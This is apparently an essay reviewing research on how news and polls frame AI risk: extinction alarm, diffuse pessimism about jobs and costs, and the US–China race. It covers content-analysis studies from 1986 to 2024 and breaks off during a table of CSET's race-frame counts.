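# How the public framing of AI risk has changed: alarm, diffuse pessimism and the race with China

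## Framing, AI risk and the idea of a race: the terms and a short chronology

The public framing of AI risk is how journalists, politicians, companies and campaigners present the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including which dangers they pick out, whom they hold responsible and what they want done. Three framings recur. In the first, AI is a cause for alarm because people could lose control of it or even die out. In the second, it is one more reason to expect life to get worse, alongside higher electricity prices, job losses and fake videos. In the third, the main danger is that China gets ahead. Commentators often say that the alarm of 2023 has faded into a general gloom and that the race with China now dominates the coverage. Both claims sound plausible, but they mix up things that researchers measure in quite different ways, so the terms need some care.

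### One product launch, three news stories

Most researchers start from the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out in a text, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. In that frame, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral charge, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

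The same thing happens with AI. Suppose that Northgate, an invented American company, releases an assistant that can do a week of office work without supervision. A reporter could open the story like this:

> On Tuesday, Northgate released an AI that runs unsupervised for a week. Four days earlier, one of its researchers had quit, warning that the company cannot reliably stop the system once it starts.

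The problem is loss of control and the cause is a firm that has released something it has not mastered. The remedy more or less suggests itself: halt the release, test the thing properly, pass a law. A second reporter leaves the same press event and writes:

> If you keep books, answer phones or draft contracts for a living, the assistant Northgate began selling on Tuesday can do your work for less money. Households near the company's data centre have just received higher electricity bills.

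Nobody dies in this one. The cause is ordinary (companies cut costs and other people pay), and the remedies are many and small: retraining, a different electricity tariff, a limit on where data centres go. None of them would fix the whole. A third reporter writes:

> America is back in front. Northgate's new assistant, out on Tuesday, does in a week what takes the best Chinese system a month, and engineers in Hangzhou are already working to close the gap.

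In this story, the danger is coming second, the cause is a determined rival, and the remedy is more chips, more power stations and fewer rules. The product itself poses no danger. A pause, which was the first reporter's remedy, is now the threat. American politics in autumn 2026 followed this pattern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Donald Trump resisted one because China might gain an advantage.

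A frame need not have all four of Entman's parts. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he did not say what anyone should do about it. His frame had a problem and a culprit but, on her reading, no remedy. Entman thought such omissions mattered as much as what a frame includes, since most readers do not supply a missing cause or remedy from memory.

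Researchers use the word "frame" for two different things, and the difference affects what experiments can show. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as meaning that 200 people "will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same option was described as meaning that 400 people "will die", 22% did. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, follows earlier authors in calling different wordings of the same facts equivalence frames, and distinguishes them from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of a story. The three Northgate openings are emphasis frames. Only the alarmed one mentions a resignation, so if it frightens readers,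 the cause could be the framing or the news that somebody quit.

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar criticise this looseness, arguing that researchers use "framing" so broadly that it covers nearly every kind of media effect and explains very little. Graves-Sandriman keeps Entman's definition but adds four tests from earlier work: a frame must have recognisable features of language, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell apart from other frames, and be visible to someone other than the researcher. Talk of an AI race easily passes the first two tests but has more trouble with the third, because people who are alarmed about AI also talk about a race.

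### What journalists write, what people answer and what people care about

Claims about "the public mood" on AI tend to conflate three things: what journalists emphasize in their stories, what people say when pollsters ask them about AI, and how much people care about AI unprompted. Any one of these can change without the others.

The evidence about the stories comes from content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of features in a defined set of texts. In a small study, Graves-Sandriman gathered 240 British articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), read 20 of them closely for themes, and listed words that signalled each theme. She then used software to search the whole set for those words and went back through the articles to discard hits where the context changed the meaning. Other projects work with far more text. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers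 12,924 stories from four regions since 2022 and infers the lesson of each one. It finds that North American stories stress caution more than innovation or collaboration.

Neither method can show that any reader changed their mind. Entman argued that a frame researchers detect in a text may have no influence on the audience, because readers bring their own ideas to it. He also thought that coders who only count positive and negative remarks could misrepresent what most readers take away, because they give a headline the same weight as a remark in the nineteenth paragraph.

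Polls with set answers measure opinion, but they have the opposite weakness, because they record what people say after someone else has raised the subject and chosen the words. Entman cites a case from the AIDS crisis in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that results on AI depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that what people think differs from how they feel and what they do. Still, most of the evidence comes from polls. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% used surveys and 3.2% analysed news media.

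How much people care about an issue is called its salience, meaning how much it is on their minds before anyone prompts them. Entman uses the same word for how noticeable a piece of information is in a text, which causes some confusion. The classic measure is an open question with no list of answers, such as Gallup's (2026) "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the trend table of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category nearest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September 2026. The government was at 26% and the cost of living at 17%. The category for the situation with China had no figure in September.

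In a poll from the same season that offered set answers, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The two results are compatible because people can hold a firm view on AI and still name rent as the country's biggest problem, as millions evidently do.

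The 1% figure probably understates concern about AI. The question pushes people towards one answer, so somebody who ranks AI second may not be counted, and a bookkeeper who fears for her job may well say "the economy" when she means AI. Other surveys read out a list of issues, which lets people call several important and reminds them of some they might not have thought of. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports one such survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked voters how important particular issues were to their vote. AI also ranks well below the economy and living costs on a less restrictive measure, in an AP-NORC survey described in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). In a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which suggests that people can feel strongly about a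 local data centre even when AI ranks low as a national issue.

The proposed link between coverage and salience is agenda-setting, the influence of news on which issues people think about. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's view that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign by asking 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, what the government should concentrate on. They then sorted the answers, and the content of the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town, into the same 15 categories. The emphasis on the main issues in major news items had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis among voters,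 where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation does not prove the agenda-setting effect. They compared a group of voters with a group of news outlets in one town at one time, and both groups could have been following the candidates. If agenda-setting does work for AI, all three Northgate stories should make AI more salient, including the cheerful one about America regaining the lead.

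### Alarm and diffuse pessimism

Alarm is acute public fear of a specific, severe danger, such as loss of control of AI. The most extreme such danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster for humanity. Alarm tends to be tied to a predicted date and often to a particular person. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a clear example.

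Diffuse pessimism is a broad expectation that AI will make things worse through many harms rather than one catastrophe. The term is a descriptive label, and pollsters have no standard scale for it. Other researchers use different categories. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a study that sorted talk of AI risk into existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and "effective accelerationism", the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. Without a scale, almost any bad poll could be read as evidence of diffuse pessimism, so it helps to state in advance what would support it. People would have to express concern about many harms, expect little good from AI, and give roughly the same answers even when a dramatic warning filled the news.

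The first condition is hard to check because a country can look diffusely pessimistic in the totals even if each person has only one fear. Smith (2023), in *Why Americans fear the AI future*, pointed out that different people fear different things: some in the technology world fear extinction, workers fear for their jobs, national security specialists worry about autonomous weapons and activists about racist software. We therefore need to know whether the same people hold several fears, and totals are sometimes enough to show that some do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters from October 2026, which the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 84% thought AI threatened American workers and 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future, so at least 46% must hold both views. But the second worry is typical of alarm, so the same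 respondents could be evidence of either alarm or diffuse pessimism.

Surveys need a separate question to measure low hope, because people who are worried can also be hopeful. Dreksler and colleagues note that many respondents express positive and negative feelings together. Only a poll that repeats the same wording before and after a warning can show that opinion did not move, and Dreksler and colleagues list good tracking studies among the things the field lacks. Even an unchanged result would be ambiguous, because people may have dismissed the warning, never heard it, or already been so worried that their concern had little room to rise.

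### Which race, and between whom

The race frame presents AI development as a contest that one country or company will win. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers have counted the frame in news coverage, calls it the Competition frame. Other subjects are framed this way too. Graves-Sandriman cites a 2009 list of frames for science policy that included "competitiveness" and "conflict/strategy", and political reporters have long preferred covering the contest to covering the issues. McCombs and Shaw found that in the 1968 campaign, 35% of the major coverage of the candidate George Wallace analysed the campaign itself, including whether he could win.

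Headlines use "AI race" for two different things, competition between companies and competition between countries. OpenAI and Google compete for customers and prestige, and a government that dislikes the pace can pass a law that binds both firms. No authority can bind both the United States and China in this way, so their governments can only bargain, or try to outbuild and obstruct each other. A researcher who counts every "AI race" headline as evidence about China will count far too many.

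The word does not always imply approval. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon accused the industry of failing to grasp the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In Coxon's account the rush causes the danger, whereas the race frame proper treats losing as the danger.

Accounts of the race also differ on its goal. One possible goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Those who think in these terms often expect whoever builds it first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give lasting dominance over all rivals. If they are right, coming second is worth very little, and it makes sense to concentrate computing power in a few laboratories and keep chips from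 the other side. The other possible goal is to spread AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals and offices. That contest has no end point, so a country that adopts a tool two years late loses two years of benefit but can still catch up. Sensible policies for it include training, cheap models and reliable electricity.

Politicians seldom say which of these they mean. Trump reportedly worried that China would "gain an advantage", which could mean either. Public opinion research is of little help here, since Biały and colleagues found AGI almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed, even though the strongest versions of both the alarm and the race depend on AGI.

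### Chronology, 2014–2026

- December 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
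- November 2022: OpenAI releases its chatbot ChatGPT to the public at no cost.
- March 2023: A second Future of Life Institute letter asks laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures sign a statement on extinction risk, as AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recalls.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a low-cost model that rivals leading American ones.
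- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his warning soon dominates headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).
- By early October 2026: Trump announces that several leading AI developers have agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, 商傳媒 reports.

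## Tone and risk in news coverage, 1986 to 2026

Studies that together counted AI stories from 1986 to the end of 2024 found mostly business and technology news. The list of worries in the coverage grew longer over time, with human extinction well down the list. A common complaint is that AI journalism mainly spreads fear, while other critics say that journalists repeat whatever AI companies promise. Garvey and Maskal called the supposed fearmongering "Terminator Syndrome", but the news they examined mostly showed AI in a positive light, as *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) recounts.

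### Mostly hopeful, with growing worries: 1986 to 2021

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz produced the longest series, which covers *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They collected yes-or-no labels for whether particular themes appeared in a text, so they could track individual concerns over time. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) summarises the result as optimism overall, with growing concern about various harms in the later years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions loss of control as one of the growing concerns, so this fear was increasing in the newspaper's coverage years before ChatGPT.

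Chuan and colleagues searched five American dailies (*The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post*) for articles from January 2009 to September 2018 containing "artificial intelligence" and reported finding 2,485. Three graduate students coded a sample of 399, and all the percentages are based on that sample. Although the study covered five newspapers, *The New York Times* supplied about two thirds of the articles, and the *New York Post*, the only tabloid, supplied 14. (The printed counts for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the count for the *Los Angeles Times*, so the total may include that paper twice.) The sample also has few articles from the early years, with four from 2009 compared with about 140 from 2018.

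Business and the economy was the main topic of about 35% of the sample, and threats were the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles. At least one benefit of AI appeared in 53% of articles and at least one risk in 48%. The coders also rated how specific each claim was, and found that reporters described misuse, job losses and privacy problems in more detail than any benefit, but stayed vague about threats to human existence and about AI as a "runaway train". Ethics was the fastest-growing subject, up from 8% of articles in 2017 to 27% in 2018.

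*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) covers 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *Gizmodo* and *The New York Times*. Software sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. Two researchers coded 210 of them by hand and agreed with the software in 90% of cases. The largest group was about robots in culture (691 articles), followed by research (564). Stories about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. A group on China, international politics and AI competition emerged around 2016 and contained 112 articles, under 4% of the total. CSET counted the race frame directly, so its figures are a better guide to that subject.

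To find risks, Nguyen and Hekman had software search for a list of phrases related to biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. A little over half of the articles contained at least one. (They report both 54.9% and 1,761 articles, but 1,761 would be 56.8%.) References to these risks became more frequent over the decade, and the tone became more critical. The list had no entry for loss of control or extinction, so these figures don't measure coverage of those risks.

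### The last two years before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined articles from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students coded 208 articles in which AI was the central topic: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. They recorded, among other things, whether benefits or costs dominated, whom the reporter quoted, and whether the article used the language of hype ("revolutionary") or of disappointment.

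Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but outlets differed widely. At *The Wall Street Journal* benefits led by 58% to 27%, while at *The Washington Post* costs led by 50% to 29%. Most articles used neither hype nor disappointment, though disappointment was more common than hype. The most frequent criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI had shortcomings, and few articles raised fears about its power. Mass job losses came up in five of the 208 articles and a threat to humanity in only a few, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

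The sharpest differences depended on whom reporters quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, researchers and other experts from outside companies in 134, and activists in eight. This looks like strong support for the view that the industry controls its own coverage, though some of the gap must come from the choice of story. A product launch, for example, is already good news, and a reporter covering it will call the company that made the product.

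*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers an overlapping period, from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, which ended 13 days before ChatGPT's release. The study used one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries, the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven coders found a definite storyline about AI in 1,588 of 2,594 articles. The most common storyline presented AI as progress (35.5% of the storylines), usually favourably, and the least common concerned ethics. Journalists supplied 63% of the storylines in their own voice, compared with 13% for business people and 3% for politicians, so the favourable coverage did not come only from companies.

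### How software turns articles into a trend line

Few teams can afford to read fifteen thousand articles, so the longer studies that reach past 2022 rely on software. Their results depend on how the software works. The simplest technique is the sentiment score, and Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, is a good example of how it is done:

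1. Search a database. Paluch took news and magazine articles from 2018 to 2024 that contained the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", dropped opinion pieces, and kept 14 American outlets, which left 14,752 articles.
2. Look up the words. A program called LIWC uses lists of emotional words to give each article a tone score, where higher means more positive. A second dictionary contains words that anticipate good or bad developments, and Paluch subtracts the bad from the good to get a measure of "foresight".
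3. Put the scores on a common scale. This means subtracting the average of all the articles and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An average article then scores 0, and an article at −1 is clearly gloomier than most.
4. Fit a straight line through the scores by date, with an allowance for outlets that are always gloomier than others. The slope of the line is the trend.

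The second step is the weak one, because a negative word is not a claim about risk. Suppose a newspaper prints "Northgate's AI spotted a deadly cancer that doctors had missed". This is good news about AI, but it contains the words "deadly", "cancer" and "missed". Suppose another prints "Northgate is proud and excited to replace its friendly support staff". This is bad news, but it contains "proud", "excited" and "friendly". A word list will tend to rate the first headline as negative and the second as positive.

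Such sentences would not distort the trend if they made up the same share of coverage every year, but the subjects of the stories change. Once AI appears in stories about elections, wars and lawsuits, the wording becomes more negative even if no reporter has changed their mind about AI.

Newer software takes context into account. Jain and Ranganathan scored 22,230 articles from ten technology sites, published between 2006 and July 2024, using a language model that estimates how likely each chunk of text is to be negative, neutral or positive. They then averaged the scores across chunks. This method should handle the cancer example better, but the model was trained on 58 million tweets, which are not much like a long feature in *Wired*. The results also change abruptly. The average article scored 67% positive in April 2024 but more than 50% negative by July. A change in the mix of stories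 or outlets seems a more likely explanation than ten technology sites turning against AI in three months.

Two teams scored the tone of *Gizmodo*, which allows a rough comparison of their results. The site was the most positive of the four outlets in Nguyen and Hekman's data, which stop in 2021, but more negative than positive in Jain and Ranganathan's, which run to 2024. Its coverage may have become more negative after 2021, or the two teams' programs may score the same text differently.

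Zai and colleagues ran a better test by analysing their newspapers both by hand and by software. Both methods found that progress was the most common storyline and ethics the least common. But in stories about progress and about the economy, the human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software also gave politicians 33% of the speaking roles, compared with 3% in the hand count, because it treated anyone who was the subject of a sentence as a speaker. This was one test of one type of software, but it gives some reason to doubt software-based findings that the news has become gloomy.

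A topic model measures what articles are about. Jain and Ranganathan used the standard kind, latent Dirichlet allocation. The researcher removes very common words, ignores the order of the rest, and chooses how many topics to look for. The software then finds that many groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles, and describes each article as a mixture of them, such as 60% of one topic and 40% of another. A person has to name each topic from its list of words, for example by calling "startup, million, founder, market, investor" "investment". Averaging a topic's share over all the articles in a month gives one point on the trend line.

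Rare themes are easy to miss when an analysis uses few topics. Jain and Ranganathan used 14 for the 8,555 articles in the period after ChatGPT, so a theme that fills 2% or 3% of the coverage will probably disappear into a larger one. They found no topic about control of AI, and suggested that the growth of "governance and regulation" might reflect it. It may, but that topic could also include stories about copyright rules. *Method, Mind, and Morality* applies a newer technique to 371,312 newspaper articles, which can produce 100 or 200 topics before they stop making sense. It also analyses only the sentences close to an AI term, on average 84 words out of 789, because an article that mentions AI may be mostly about something else.

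### Coverage since ChatGPT

The change in the volume of coverage is the least doubtful. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles in their three dailies from 2010 to 2024. The number rose to a peak in 2019, dipped, then surged in 2023.

The change in tone is much smaller. Tone worsened between 2018 and 2024 by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 over the whole period, although Paluch had predicted an improvement in a plan registered before the main analysis. If the scores follow a bell curve, an article from the end of 2024 would be gloomier than one from the start of 2018 about 56 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no change. The decline is statistically significant but too small for newspaper readers to notice.

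The foresight measure moved in the opposite direction, as hopeful words about the future increased relative to fearful ones by 0.026 standard deviations a year. American coverage became slightly more negative in its general vocabulary but slightly more optimistic about what was coming. This does not fit diffuse pessimism, which would also require expectations of the future to worsen. Paluch's search phrase may have influenced the result, because it missed articles that used only "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", labels that became common in the years that matter most.

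Paluch also looked for sudden changes in the 30 days after three releases by OpenAI. Across all outlets, the release of ChatGPT made no significant difference to the trend in either measure. The only significant fall in tone followed the release of GPT-3, an earlier model that mostly interested specialists, on 28 May 2020, but the timing suggests another cause. The police killing of George Floyd three days earlier set off protests across the United States, and within weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had pulled back from selling facial recognition to the police. Stories about those decisions would contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" and many negative words.

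On the technology sites, Jain and Ranganathan found that the positive and negative shares of the average article both grew after November 2022, while the neutral share shrank. Positive sentiment remained more common overall. Business and investment became the most frequent topic, and the negative share rose most steeply in articles about governance and regulation. They interpret the growth in both shares as growing polarisation, but because they averaged the scores within each article, it could also mean that a typical article now contains both an excited paragraph and a worried one.

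João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared the stories journalists told about AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes the open letters of 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but no systematic hype. All three newspapers repeatedly presented AI as bound to transform society in a direction nobody can yet foresee. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were also common. Magalhães thinks that journalists who present AI as inevitable serve the interests of the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

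His point shows why "positive" and "negative" are poor labels for some of this coverage. A comparison with nuclear weapons frightens readers but also promotes the product as enormously powerful, and a tone score would capture only the fear.

All of these series stop before 2025, so they cannot show how newspapers covered DeepSeek's release of R1 or Coxon's later resignation from Anthropic.

### Which risks get into the news

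Two studies by the same three researchers examine which harms journalists report. For the larger, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos downloaded 42,853 English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI, summarise each negative effect in a sentence, and sort the summaries into categories. In all, 16,312 articles reported at least one harm.

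| Category of risk | Share of the articles that report a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (mainly economic harm and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (mainly privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance and harm to mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abuse images and hate speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

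The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories. Its share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. The category includes extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war. Even with this broad definition, it covers only about 1,180 articles, or roughly one in 36 of the AI stories the team downloaded.

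The ranking is approximate and leaves out some kinds of risk. Allaham and colleagues started with 12 broad categories but dropped six because GPT-4o was bad at recognising them, so existential risk is fifth among the remaining six. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 across all the categories on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Many of its mistakes were defensible second choices, but it put about 15% of the summaries in a test sample into a plainly wrong category.

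A more serious limitation is that the figures combine 34 months, so they can't show whether alarm rose briefly and then faded or stayed at a steady low level. For example, if existential risk filled 20% of risk coverage for five months around the open letters of 2023 and 5% for the other 29, with the same number of articles each month, the average would be 7.2%, the same as in the table.

The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), uses the same news database and the same months as the first, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers six countries and sorts 12,385 articles that report a harm into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of existing lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category in the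 United States (37.3%) and South Africa (44.6%). In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, the most common was deliberate misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks.

This list has no separate category for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots whose safeguards break easily. That category accounts for 20.0% of the American articles, but the share about extinction is much lower.

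The worries on both lists cover many harms and mostly concern money, deception and rights. This is the range of worries we would expect diffuse pessimism to produce in the news. But the articles date from 2022 to 2024, a period that includes the supposed height of the alarm. If newspapers were already writing mainly about jobs, fakes and privacy in those years, their coverage cannot simply have moved from alarm to diffuse pessimism, because alarm would have had to dominate it first.

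### Left, right and the business pages

An outlet's political leaning affects which risks it reports more than it affects the overall tone. In the 27-country study, which used bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, outlets at both ends of the political spectrum reported more risks than the least biased ones. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the harm-reporting articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. Environmental risk was more common on the left, at 2.4% compared with 0.7% on the right. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-biased outlets raised existential risk, but that part of the sample included very few such outlets.

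The six-country study looks more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. Misuse of AI was the top concern on the right, at 43.1% of articles, compared with 36.2% on the left. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was narrowly the top concern on the left, at 36.7%, compared with 25.7% on the right. More surprisingly, right-biased outlets also raised discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1% of articles compared with 24.9% on the left.

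Right-biased and left-biased outlets both covered discrimination by AI, but their stories would lead to very different laws. Right-biased outlets reported that ChatGPT's answers could be skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial recognition error.

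Stories about AI safety divided in a similar way. Left-biased outlets tended to write about unreliable products, such as a chatbot with crude safeguards, while right-biased outlets wrote more about mass harm, extinction or loss of control over civilisation. This finding rests on the team's reading of examples, and right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles. Still, it fits the 27-country result, and it means that the left-wing press did not specialise in the most extreme fears about AI.

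The right-leaning *Wall Street Journal* was by far the most positive of the three newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied, which seems at first to suggest the opposite. But it is a business paper, and it wrote about economic benefits more than the other two did. Right-leaning outlets include both financial dailies and populist websites, which have little in common on AI. In Paluch's American sample, tone declined at about the same rate in left, centre and right outlets, and the growing hope about the future came mainly from the centre. In the month after ChatGPT's release, the trend in tone turned slightly upwards on the left and in the centre and downwards on the right.

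### Fear, hype and what each side counted

The belief that the press mainly spreads fear is wrong for the newspapers and news sites in these samples. The two studies by Allaham's team test it most directly, because they started from AI stories of every kind. In the 27-country study, 38% of the downloaded articles reported any harm, as did 40% in the six-country study, and most of these articles were about harms well short of catastrophe. The hand counts by Chuan's and Vicsek's teams also put benefits somewhat ahead of risks. Vicsek's team and Nguyen and Hekman did find some drawback in more than half of their articles. But in Vicsek's sample, where at least 64% mentioned a cost, the most common one was that AI had shortcomings, and Nguyen and Hekman's software counted the word "privacy" as a sign of risk.

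The charge of hype is slightly better supported. Vicsek and colleagues cite several writers who have described public talk about AI as dominated by hype since the late 2010s. They also quote a 2022 article in *The Washington Post* in which Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and her colleague Margaret Mitchell urged journalists to stop "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems". In the same year, Chubb and colleagues reported that AI experts thought the public debate lacked stories about ordinary, limited AI. However, Vicsek's coders found ordinary, limited AI in most of the articles they read from that time.

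The two sides relied on different evidence, and the critics often did not count articles at all. Chubb and colleagues reported experts' impressions, while Gebru and Mitchell argued against a way of promoting AI. Vicsek and colleagues included every article in three newspapers that had AI as its central topic and weighted them equally, so a routine report on warehouse software counted as much as a front-page prediction about AI. Readers do not remember all articles equally. Someone who forgets 35 stories about chips and funding rounds but remembers the 36th, about extinction, will sincerely believe that the papers are full of doom.

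The counts also support one version of the hype charge, which is that coverage can suit the industry very well while staying sober in tone. Reporters seldom used the language of miracles, but they covered AI largely as business news and wrote most favourably when a story included nobody without a stake. They also quoted people from companies more than any other outsiders, though Vicsek's and Zai's teams found that scientists and other experts were quoted almost as often. Magalhães's complaint about inevitability fits this version of the charge too.

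Critics of sensationalism have one good reply, that researchers have mostly looked where it is least likely. Fast and Horvitz, Chuan's team, Nguyen and Hekman, Vicsek's team, and Magalhães and Smit all sampled *The New York Times*. Chuan and colleagues found just 14 articles in their one tabloid. Zai and colleagues included four tabloids but pooled them with the quality papers. The 27-country study removed outlets rated as conspiracy sites or questionable sources, which is sensible when studying news but doesn't help in studying scaremongering. It also lost most of its articles to paywalls and dead links. None of these studies covers television or YouTube.

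Headlines may also differ from the articles below them. Vicsek and colleagues note that most research on the period after ChatGPT analyses only headlines or parts of articles, because there is so much coverage. Some of these studies found more emphasis on concerns and risks than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Many people see only the headline, so an editor who puts "could end humanity" above a balanced article may have more influence than the reporter who wrote it. A count of tabloid and television headlines from 2023 to 2026 would be the fairest test of the fear-mongering charge, and it could still support the critics.

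## How often the news describes AI as a race

Only one research group appears to have tracked over several years how often the news describes AI as a race, and its count stops in 2020. The group published its first study, CSET's *Mainframes*, in August 2020 and a much larger one in May 2021. The larger study found that the race was easily the most common of four ways of presenting AI, but that it appeared in only about one in 75 of the articles that mentioned AI. People can therefore cite the study for or against the claim that the race dominates the coverage.

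### Three outlets, 2012 to 2019

For the first study, CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from the news agency Reuters, the defence news site *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They defined the race frame broadly to include arms races, battles for talent, struggles for regional supremacy, and comparisons with the Cold War or with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

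The researchers also recorded why each article mentioned the race. A senator who wants more money for AI because China is catching up uses the frame for motivation, while a news report that two countries are competing uses it for explanation. An essay arguing that talk of an arms race is dangerous counts as critique, so some of the articles in the count were criticizing the idea of a race. Explanation was the most common purpose, but motivation and critique made up a growing share, and both were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion and analysis as well as news, than in Reuters.

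The number of race articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took this as a sign that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse. However, two of the three outlets specialise in defence or foreign affairs, which we would expect to involve rivalry between states, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary news.

### Four frames in 7.9 million articles

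In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched far more text. Their 7.9 million articles were published in English by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, and 125,567 of them mentioned AI. They looked for Competition and three other frames. "Killer Robots" covers weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision, "World Without Work" covers AI that replaces human labour, and "Economic Gold Rush" covers AI that makes the world economy much richer.

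| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
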